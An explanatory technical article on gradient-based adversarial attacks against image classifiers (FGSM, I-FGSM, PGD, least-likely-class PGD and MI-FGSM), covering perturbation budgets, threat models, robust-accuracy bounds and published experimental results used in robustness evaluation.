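# Standard gradient attacks on image classifiers: PGD, least-likely targeted PGD and momentum iterative FGSM

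## Adversarial inputs, perturbation budgets and attacker access

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial input is a picture that someone has altered, usually by an amount too small to notice, to make the classifier return a wrong label. Projected gradient descent (PGD), its variant aimed at the least-likely class, and the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) are three standard procedures for computing such alterations. Researchers mostly use them to measure how often a model still gives the right label when attacked under fixed rules.

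### The discovery in deep networks

The idea is older than deep learning. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists adversarial inputs against linear spam filters from 2004. It credits two groups with discovering independently, in 2013, that gradient-based optimisation produces such inputs for neural networks. One of the two, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f answer l:

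minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps every pixel's brightness between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for deep networks in general, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, on an approximate version that balances the size of r against the network's error on l. This method worked on every image they tried. AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, classified every altered picture they displayed as "ostrich", and the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

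Two further experiments showed that this was not just ordinary sensitivity to noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST training images into two halves, built adversarial inputs using a network trained on one half, and tested them on other networks. A network with a different architecture trained on the same half mislabelled 26.2% of them, and a network trained on the other half mislabelled 5.9%. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, those figures rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused errors of under 3%. An attacker can therefore fool a model without access to its weights, though much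 less reliably than with access.

### Logits, loss and the gradient with respect to the input

For each class i the network computes a score zᵢ, which researchers call a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the network does on an image x whose true class is y:

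L(x, y) = −log p(y)

If a three-class network gives logits of 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.17. If a change to the image moves the logits to 1.5, 2 and 0, the true class's probability falls to 0.35, the loss rises to 1.05, and the predicted label changes to the second class. Attackers work with the loss because it changes smoothly with the pixels, whereas the predicted label stays the same until it switches abruptly. The loss is only a proxy for misclassification, since it can rise substantially without the label changing.

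Training and attacking use the same calculus. In training, backpropagation works out how the loss would change with each weight, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker holds the weights still and carries the calculation one stage further back, to the pixels. The result, ∇ₓL(x, y), has one entry for every pixel value and gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For a small change δ,

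L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(x, y)

The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is pᵢ for a wrong class and p(y) − 1 for the true class. In the example, these values are −0.16 for the true class and 0.11 and 0.04 for the other two, so the loss increases fastest when the true logit falls and the others rise, with the likelier wrong class rising more. The rest of the backward pass converts these derivatives into a gradient over the pixels. The linear approximation holds only close to x because a deep network is nonlinear, so attacks that recompute the gradient after each small step can do better than those that take one large step.

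### The perturbation ball and projection

With no limit on δ, the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a truck, and the classifier would be correct to change its label. A threat model rules this out. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For images, the assumption about capabilities is nearly always that the altered image must lie within a distance ε of the original. This limit is called the epsilon budget, and the set of all images within it is the perturbation ball. Evaluators choose ε so that, as far as they can judge, every image in the ball has the same true class as the original.

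Two ways of measuring distance account for most of the work:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

The ℓ∞ ball is a box in which every pixel value can move by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 ball is round and limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many. Neither ball contains the other at the usual sizes. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs, has 3,072 pixel values. Moving all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, far outside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. But that ℓ2 ball allows a single value to change by 0.5, which an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids.

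A gradient step may carry the image out of the ball. Projection brings it back to the nearest point inside, and *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives the closed forms for both cases:

ℓ∞: replace each δᵢ by max(min(δᵢ, ε), −ε)

ℓ2: replace δ by δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

If the change δ is (0.05, −0.01, 0.03) and ε is 0.031, the ℓ∞ projection cuts the first entry to 0.031 and leaves the others alone. The ℓ2 projection shrinks all three entries by the same factor, to roughly (0.026, −0.005, 0.016), because the vector's length, 0.059, exceeds ε. The attack then clips x + δ to the legal pixel range. This cannot push the image out of the ball, because the original image x is within the legal range and clipping can only move each pixel closer to its original value.

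Papers state ε on one of two scales. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while most code divides by 255 and works from 0 to 1, so an ε of 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses both, with budgets for photographs on the 0 to 255 scale and a budget of 0.3 for MNIST on the 0 to 1 scale. The MNIST budget allows changes of 76.5 levels, nearly five times the budget of 16 used for photographs. Rounding 8/255 to 0.03 makes the attack slightly weaker, because 0.03 is 7.65 levels. Preprocessing can introduce a third scale. Many networks subtract a mean from the pixels and divide by a standard deviation, about 0.2 on CIFAR-10, which turns a budget of 8/255 into about 0.155. The usual remedy is to treat the preprocessing as part of the model, so that the attack acts on raw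 pixels.

### Access and goals

A white-box attacker can compute gradients through the model under attack, which requires access to its weights. NIST defines "white-box" more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and reserves "black-box" for attackers with little or no knowledge. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that papers used these terms for different threat models.

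An attacker without the weights has two options. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial input on another model, the surrogate, and hopes that it carries over to the target, as adversarial inputs did between the MNIST networks of 2013. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target and learns from its outputs. Score-based queries return probabilities or logits, from which the attacker can estimate a gradient. Decision-based queries return only the label.

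Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should assume a white-box attacker who also knows the defence, following the principle in cryptography that security should not depend on a secret design. The best white-box attack is also at least as strong as the best black-box one, because an attacker with the weights can ignore them and run a black-box attack. If a black-box attack does better in an evaluation, something is wrong with the white-box attack.

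The attacker's goal may be untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do, or targeted, meaning one chosen wrong label t. A tutorial for an attack library, SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, writes the two as mirror images:

untargeted: maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

targeted: minimise L(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The untargeted attack increases the loss on the true label, while the targeted attack decreases the loss on the target label t. Any image classified as t also meets the untargeted goal, so the targeted goal is harder, and how much harder depends on t. Carlini and Wagner (2016) therefore reported results for the easiest target, the hardest target and a random one in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

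The three attacks search the ball in different ways. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard the form of PGD that takes T gradient steps (iterations) of size α, projects after each one, and usually begins at a random point in the ball (a random start). Repeating the whole run from a new random point is called a restart. PGD_LL runs the same loop as PGD but towards the least-likely class, the one to which the model gives the lowest probability on the clean image. MI-FGSM adds momentum to FGSM, the one-step method of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by accumulating the gradients of successive steps and moving along the sign of the accumulated gradient.

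### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

According to *VanillaBench* (2026), papers on new robust models customarily report accuracy on clean test images and accuracy under a standard attack. The second figure estimates robust accuracy, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly for every allowed perturbation. Attack success rate depends on the attacker's goal and on which images are counted, so it is not always 100% minus accuracy under attack. If a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly and 45 correctly under an untargeted attack, its accuracy under attack is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% if only the 90 count, and 55% if the evaluator includes the ten that the model already misclassified. If the attacker instead wanted one particular label and obtained it on 30 of the 90, the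 targeted success rate would be 33%, while accuracy could still be 45%.

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because the model must be correct under every allowed perturbation. If an attack finds one image in the ball that the model mislabels, the model is not robust on that test image, and anyone can check the result. If the attack finds none, it has shown only that the model correctly labels the points it visited. A CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255 has up to 17 possible settings for each of its 3,072 values, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰ neighbours, of which an attack with 100 steps and ten restarts visits about a thousand. Using the gradient makes the search far better than blind sampling, but the attack can still miss a mislabelled image. Determining exactly whether one exists is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, according to Croce and colleagues. True robust accuracy is therefore never higher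 than accuracy under attack on the same images, and may be much lower.

The SecML-Torch tutorial runs PGD on five images with three software implementations, using the same budget, step size and number of steps. Two of them leave the model with 0% accuracy, and the third leaves it with 20%, which means one image is still classified correctly. The model's robust accuracy on the five images is therefore 0%, and the third run missed an adversarial input that exists for the remaining image.

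The gap can be much larger. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) tested an MNIST model that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it learned from adversarial inputs generated during training, in this case with ℓ∞ changes. On 1,000 test images with ℓ2 changes, PGD with 200 iterations and ten restarts left 68.8% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack, a decision-based method that sees only labels, left 18.2%. Accuracy fell to 13.6% when an image counted as robust only if it withstood all the paper's ℓ2 attacks. Since a label-only attack beat one with full access to the weights, the cause was probably gradient masking, in which the model's gradients mislead the attack and make the model look more robust than it is. Carlini and colleagues stress that masking can make an attack fail without removing any adversarial inputs.

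Current models show a milder version of this effect. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of robust classifiers for ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images that the earlier ones failed on. At ε = 4/255, eleven of these models score between 2.3 and 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. This is enough to change the order of two models. One wide residual network is more accurate than a small transformer under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%), although the second gap is only seven images in a thousand.

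Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counts an image only if a verifier proves the model robust throughout the ball, and the share of such images is the lower bound. Croce and colleagues rely on attacks for their benchmark because certified bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy.

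## From one gradient step to many, 2014 to 2016

The L-BFGS attack of 2013 ran a separate optimisation for every image, which made it too slow to produce adversarial inputs in bulk. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the search with a formula that needs a single backward pass through the network. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) recount in *Adversarial Examples* that Biggio's group had already used gradients to attack a linear classifier, a support vector machine and a neural network, but the attacks were allowed to change the input so much that a person could easily pick out the altered digits.

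### Deriving FGSM

The derivation starts from the linear approximation of the loss. Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y). The loss on the clean image is fixed, so the attacker wants the change δ that makes the remaining term as large as possible:

δ · g = δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δₙgₙ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and where gᵢ is negative it is −ε. Either way the term comes to ε|gᵢ|. Putting the choices together gives FGSM and the rise in loss that it predicts:

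δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

predicted increase = ε · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ = Σᵢ |gᵢ|

In lecture slides on linear classifiers, Chan (2020) gets the same answer from Hölder's inequality, by which δ · g is at most ‖δ‖∞‖g‖₁. The sign vector attains this bound, so if the loss is linear, no other perturbation in the ball increases it more.

Taking the sign discards the sizes of the gradient's entries, so a pixel that hardly matters moves as far as one that matters a lot. This happens because the ball is box-shaped, so each pixel can move by up to ε however far the others move. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves the general rule, which also covers other limits. With an ℓ2 limit, for example, the best change points along the gradient and the predicted increase is ε‖g‖₂.

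### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier computes a score w · x and labels an image "cat" whenever the score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, a picture of a cat scores 0.5, and ε is 8/255. FGSM changes each pixel value by 0.031, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by about 0.0003. In an image with four pixel values, the score would still be 0.499. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it falls by 0.96 to −0.46, and the classifier no longer labels the image "cat". If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel and the score would typically move by only 0.017.

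The general formula for the shift is εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that m changes with n. Networks usually begin training with weights proportional in size to 1/√n, so the shift grows in proportion to √n. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the network's weights would be about seven times smaller and the shift about seven times larger. They prove that vulnerability grows this way for most standard architectures before training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training and faded only under strong regularisation.

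For a linear model FGSM is exact, and *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that further iterations would gain nothing there. The experiments in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* include such a case, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. The other results were nearly as bad for the models:

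- On all ten MNIST digits with the same budget, a shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A maxout network, a deeper model, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.
- On preprocessed CIFAR-10 images with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong.
- On ImageNet, a change of about one brightness level per pixel turned a "panda" (57.7% confidence) into a "gibbon" (99.3%) for GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

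The MNIST budget is much larger than the others. The justification was that the digits are almost purely black and white, and that people can still read them after changes of that size. A control experiment also supported the point about random signs. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size per pixel still misclassified at least 86.2% of the FGSM images, so training with noise had given them almost no resistance to changes in the gradient-sign direction.

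### Where the linear prediction fails

The success of a method as crude as FGSM was the main evidence for the claim that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. FGSM shows that the linear part of the loss is enough to break an undefended network, but the loss may not stay linear all the way to the edge of the ball. Evaluators who use FGSM to measure robustness need it to stay linear that far.

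FGSM can overshoot the maximum loss even when only one pixel value changes. Let d be the change in brightness levels, and suppose that the loss is 0.20 + 0.10d − 0.01d². The slope at d = 0 is 0.10, so with a budget of 8 levels FGSM moves the full 8. The linear approximation gives a loss of 1.00 there, but the actual loss is 0.36. The maximum loss is 0.45, at d = 5. With a budget of 10 levels, FGSM would move to d = 10, where the loss is 0.20, the same as on the clean image. In a real image, moving one pixel can also change which way another should move to increase the loss.

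Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, state that FGSM is guaranteed to find the best change in the ball only if the gradient is the same everywhere inside it. Otherwise, the error of the linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the change's ℓ2 length. This hurts FGSM because it moves every pixel by the full ε, which produces the longest change that the ℓ∞ ball allows.

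On ImageNet, FGSM gained little from a larger budget. Kurakin and colleagues found that the error rate of an Inception v3 network under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69% for every budget from 2 to 32 levels. According to the linear formula, the loss should rise sixteen times as much at the top of that range as at the bottom. The larger ball also contains every image in the smaller one, so a perfect attack could not do worse with a larger budget.

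FGSM is an especially misleading test of networks that were trained on FGSM images. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet model on such images and found that it then classified FGSM images at ε = 8 more accurately than clean ones, 88.7% against 76.6%. They argued that a one-step attack using the true label changes the image in such a simple and predictable way that the network can learn to read the label from the change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a similar collapse on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the model look robust. At the same moment, the gradient at the clean image stopped resembling the gradients elsewhere in the ε-ball, so FGSM's single step no longer pointed in a useful direction.

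Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, varied the budget on a model that had collapsed in this way. Accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, although a larger budget would normally make the attack stronger. Their paper is one of several that still train on single-step attacks, because taking several gradient steps per training image requires a lot of computation. For years, few researchers have defended FGSM as a test of robustness. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Lecture 11*, strongly discourage it for both attack and defence, since it works only where the gradient at one point predicts how the model behaves nearby.

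It is less clear how much of the linear explanation holds. Many image classifiers of the 2010s used the ReLU, a function that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the logits are exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation, and it does refute the strict version. But a count of boundaries does not measure how much the gradient changes at each one, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched the damage in their experiments. Both findings are compatible with a loss that is linear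 enough for one step to do harm but too curved for one step to find the worst case.

### I-FGSM: small steps and a fresh gradient

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced this as the "basic iterative method", now also called I-FGSM:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

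Clip applies the ℓ∞ projection and then limits each pixel to the valid range. The attack starts from the clean image, with no random start, and the step size α is one brightness level.

In the one-pixel example, I-FGSM moves up one level at a time until d = 5, where the slope is zero, and stays there with the loss at 0.45. The linear prediction is off by 0.01 at each step, compared with 0.64 for FGSM's single jump. If the curvature is about constant, the error of one step is proportional to α² and an attack needs ε/α steps to reach the edge of the ball, so the total error is proportional to εα, compared with ε² for FGSM. With a budget of 8 levels and steps of one level, the total error is about an eighth of FGSM's.

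Measurements of gradients along an attack's path support the case for recomputing them. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) found that successive gradients of a model with ordinary training were moderately aligned at first and became less aligned as the attack went on. Adversarial training does not reliably keep them aligned. The average cosine similarity at the first step was 0.76 for a model trained with ε = 0.1 but only 0.20 for one trained with ε = 0.2.

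Kurakin and colleagues set the number of iterations by a rule of thumb, with ε in brightness levels:

T = min(ε + 4, 1.25ε)

The rule gives 5 iterations at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They wanted enough steps for the image to reach the edge of the ball, but few enough to keep the computation for their experiments manageable. The number of steps does not depend on whether the loss has stopped rising.

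The iteration count leaves little margin. A pixel that always moves in the same direction needs ε steps to reach the edge, which leaves one spare step at ε = 4, two at ε = 8 and four at ε = 16. A pixel that starts in the wrong direction has to undo those steps first, so it can still reach the opposite edge after one wrong step at ε = 8 or two at ε = 16. That may be enough against an undefended network, whose loss rises steeply, but it leaves few steps to correct for misleading early gradients. Even with this small margin, an attack with 20 iterations needs 20 backward passes, compared with one for FGSM.

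### Printing and photographing the attacks

In the same paper, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images would still work if the classifier saw them through a camera. They attacked Inception v3 with full access to its weights, using FGSM, I-FGSM and the iterative attack aimed at the least-likely class, and did not adjust the attacks for the camera. They printed clean and adversarial images side by side on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and used codes in the corners of each page to straighten and crop the pictures automatically. They held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light because they wanted some uncontrolled variation.

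They measured the result with a destruction rate. It counts only images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack:

destruction rate = (attacked images that the network classifies correctly again after the photograph) / (all images on which the attack had worked before it)

If an attack fools the network on 50 images, but the network correctly labels photographs of 20 of them, the destruction rate is 40%. Each setting used 102 images. One series used images chosen at random. The other, which the paper calls prefiltered, used images on which the attack had already worked in digital form, with the network at least 80% confident in its wrong answer.

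| ε (levels) | FGSM, random | FGSM, prefiltered | I-FGSM, random | I-FGSM, prefiltered | Least-likely, random | Least-likely, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

FGSM's adversarial effect survived photographing best at every budget, and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. On the random images at ε = 16, the network's accuracy on the digital files was 36.3% under FGSM, 28.4% under I-FGSM and 1.0% under the least-likely attack. On the photographs, it was 36.4%, 49.0% and 60.0%. The samples are small, and the FGSM rate at ε = 16 is based on roughly 50 images, so the closer comparisons in the table could be chance, but the overall order is too consistent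 to be.

Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of the iterative changes, which depend on exact pixel values that printing and photographing disturb. The prefiltered series is the best evidence for this explanation. For both iterative attacks, the images that had fooled the network with high confidence were the more fragile ones at all four budgets, whereas for FGSM they were the more robust ones, as one would expect. The iterative attacks had apparently reached high confidence through fine adjustments that a camera does not preserve.

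In tests on 1,000 images at ε = 16, simulated changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successes of FGSM and I-FGSM, and fewer than 20% of those of the least-likely attack. But blur, added noise and JPEG compression, which alter the pattern from one pixel to the next, undid as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks' successes.

A second possible cause is the size of the changes, which these experiments do not separate from the first. FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε, except those already near black or white, whereas the iterative attacks often change pixels by less. Their changes are therefore smaller as well as finer, and a camera may remove small changes more easily whatever their pattern. FGSM's own destruction rate falls from 61.1% to 12.5% as ε grows, which suggests that size accounts for at least part of the difference.

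Tuning a perturbation to exact pixel values also resembles tuning it to one model's weights, and iterative attacks of this period did transfer poorly to other models. Neither sensitivity to pixel changes nor poor transfer matters to an evaluator who feeds digital images directly into the model under test. An attacker whose images must pass through a camera can account for its effects in advance, so Kurakin and colleagues regarded their success rates as a lower bound. By 2018, Mądry and colleagues could cite 3D-printed objects that a classifier got wrong from many angles and in different lighting.

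## Aiming at the least-likely class

In the 2016 printing experiments, the iterative least-likely attack, the first version of PGD_LL, was the most effective attack on digital files, but it also lost the most effectiveness when the images were printed and photographed. I-FGSM moves an image away from its true label, and any wrong label counts as success. PGD_LL instead moves the image toward a wrong label chosen in advance, the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

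### The procedure

The attack runs as follows:

1. Classify the clean image x and note the class with the lowest probability. This class is the target t, and it stays the same for the rest of the attack.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for t at the current image.
3. Move each pixel value by α in the direction that lowers this loss.
4. Project the image back into the perturbation ball and clip it to the legal pixel range.
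5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken T steps.

In symbols, with k counting the steps:

t = argminᵢ pᵢ(x)

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, t)))

The update differs from I-FGSM in that it uses the target label in the loss and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Both changes are necessary, because adding the step with the target label moves the image further from the least-likely class and usually makes the network more confident in the right answer. The target also has to stay fixed. If the attack recomputed the least-likely class at every step, it would drop each target as soon as that target's probability rose above another class's.

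Names and details vary between papers. Kurakin and colleagues write "step l.l." for a single step of size ε towards the least-likely class and "iter. l.l." for the repeated version, which starts from the clean image and uses the same step size and number of steps as their I-FGSM. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, use the names LL-FGSM and LL-PGD. Their LL-PGD also starts from the clean image, but it takes n steps of size ε/n. These steps cannot add up to more than ε, so the attack needs no projection, but a pixel reaches the edge of the ball only if all n steps move it in the same direction. With ten steps, one step in the wrong direction leaves the pixel at 0.8ε. Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, start from a random point in the ball,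 as PGD usually does. Two papers that report "least-likely PGD" may therefore have run attacks of quite different strength.

### Sled dogs

Kurakin and colleagues invented the attack to cause more serious mistakes on ImageNet. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten clearly different classes, so any wrong label is a serious mistake. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, and an untargeted attack often makes the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which they called an uninteresting error. The least-likely class is usually very different from the true one, so an attack that reaches it makes the network mistake a dog for, say, an aeroplane.

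Uninteresting errors were common in a later study. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) covers 289,244 cases in which an adversarial image built on one network fooled another. The second network assigned 84.6% of the images of dogs and other canines to a different canine class. Canines make up 130 of the 1,000 classes, so a wrong label drawn at random would be canine only about 13% of the time. Across all images, 71% of the wrong labels were among the five classes that network had ranked highest for the clean image. The tendency is strong, though the perturbation budget was large (38/255) and images that transfer to a second network may get different labels from those in a direct white-box attack.

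Ozbulak and colleagues go further and ask whether such cases should count as successful attacks, since confusing two brown dogs matters much less than misreading a road sign. The usual definition of robust accuracy does count them, because it treats any wrong label as an error. The least-likely attack keeps that definition and changes only which errors the attacker looks for.

### What each attack does to the logits

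Suppose a three-class network gives an image the probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), and the first class is correct. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss give the directions in which the two attacks try to push the three logits:

untargeted: (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02)

least-likely: (−0.90, −0.08, 0.98)

Both attacks lower the true class's logit, but they treat the second class differently. The second class is the easiest wrong answer to reach, because its logit is 2.4 below that of the true class, while the third class's is 3.8 below. The untargeted attack raises the second class four times as hard as the third, so it mostly moves toward the second. The least-likely attack lowers the second class and puts almost all its upward push into the third. Its direction vector is about ten times as long as the untargeted attack's, but this gives no advantage in itself, because the update uses the sign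 of the gradient and discards its overall size. Length matters only if the untargeted gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

The contrast grows if the second class takes the lead during the attack. With probabilities of (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), the network is already wrong and an untargeted attacker could stop. The least-likely direction is now (−0.20, −0.70, 0.90), so the attack mainly pushes down the class that has just overtaken the true one. The target class must overtake every other class, which uses part of the attack's budget, and the true class may even regain the lead on the way. An evaluator who counts any error as a success should therefore keep the first misclassified image along the path rather than check only the last one.

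On ImageNet in 2016, the least-likely attack caused far more errors than an untargeted attack with the same budget, despite the reasons above to expect fewer.

### The 2016 ImageNet results

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with budgets ε from 2 to 128 brightness levels. FGSM benefited from a larger budget only above ε = 32. Accuracy approached zero at ε = 128, but the noise was then too heavy for people to recognise the images either. I-FGSM made better adversarial images than FGSM below ε = 48, but larger budgets did not improve it. The least-likely attack made the network misclassify most images even at small budgets.

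Their second paper of that year gives exact figures for an Inception v3 with ordinary training. The table shows top-1 accuracy, with top-5 accuracy in brackets. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-ranked answers. On clean images, the network had about 78% top-1 and 94% top-5 accuracy.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
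| One-step least-likely | 30.8% (60.0%) | 27.2% (55.6%) | 27.2% (55.1%) | 29.5% (57.2%) |
| I-FGSM | 31.4% (43.1%) | 28.1% (34.8%) | 26.4% (30.2%) | 25.9% (28.8%) |
| Iterative least-likely | 23.3% (49.3%) | 5.5% (18.8%) | 1.8% (7.8%) | 0.7% (4.4%) |

At ε = 16, the iterative least-likely attack left 0.7% of images correctly classified, and I-FGSM left 25.9%. Every image that the least-likely attack pushed to a wrong label is also a valid untargeted adversarial input, so a perfect untargeted attack would have left at most 0.7%. I-FGSM therefore failed to find adversarial inputs that existed for at least a quarter of the images. The same happened on four other networks, all Inception models, in a test on 1,000 images at the same budget. I-FGSM caused error rates of 73% to 79%, and the least-likely attack caused 99% to 100%.

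The top-5 figures suggest that I-FGSM's failure was not simply due to a small budget. At ε = 16, top-1 and top-5 accuracies under I-FGSM are only 2.9 points apart, compared with almost 16 points on clean images, so hardly any image had its true class in second to fifth place. I-FGSM either pushed the true class out of the top five or left it in first place, and the share left in first place barely fell as the budget grew eightfold. If the attack had only lacked budget, many true classes would have slipped a few places, and a larger budget would have made it succeed.

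### A conflicting result for I-FGSM

A year later, I-FGSM had no such trouble. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, the paper that introduced MI-FGSM, report that I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 100.0% of images at ε = 16. On three other networks with ordinary training it succeeded on 98.6% to 99.9%. The two set-ups differ in several ways:

- **Images.** Kurakin and colleagues used the whole validation set. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 images that all seven models in their study classified correctly.
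- **Steps.** Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps of one brightness level. Dong and colleagues took 10 steps of 1.6 levels.
- **Figure reported.** The first is accuracy over all images, including those that the network got wrong anyway. The second is a success rate on images that it got right.
- **Weights.** Kurakin and colleagues trained the network in their table themselves, so the two versions of Inception v3 probably had different weights.

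Most of these can be ruled out as the main cause. Assuming that images misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, I-FGSM's success rate in the 2016 table is about 67% of the correctly classified images, still far below 100%. Images that seven models all classify correctly should, if anything, be harder to attack than average. The step size does not explain the gap either, because Dong and colleagues also ran I-FGSM with steps of one level and soon reached 100% as the budget grew. FGSM also did worse in 2016, with a success rate of roughly 55% by the same conversion, compared with 72.3% in 2017. FGSM has no iterations, so the network or the gradient computation probably held back the earlier attacks.

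The untargeted gradient may have vanished on images where the network was very confident, but this is conjecture. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang measured gradients on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The average squared length was 23.6 for correctly classified images and 7,400 for misclassified ones, and the smallest value was 3 × 10⁻³². If rounding turns such a gradient into zero, its sign is also zero and the attack never changes the image, which would fit the all-or-nothing pattern in the top-5 figures. The least-likely gradient is large on exactly these images. However, Dong and colleagues used the same cross-entropy loss without difficulty, and Inception v3 is normally trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence by giving every wrong class a small share of the training label.

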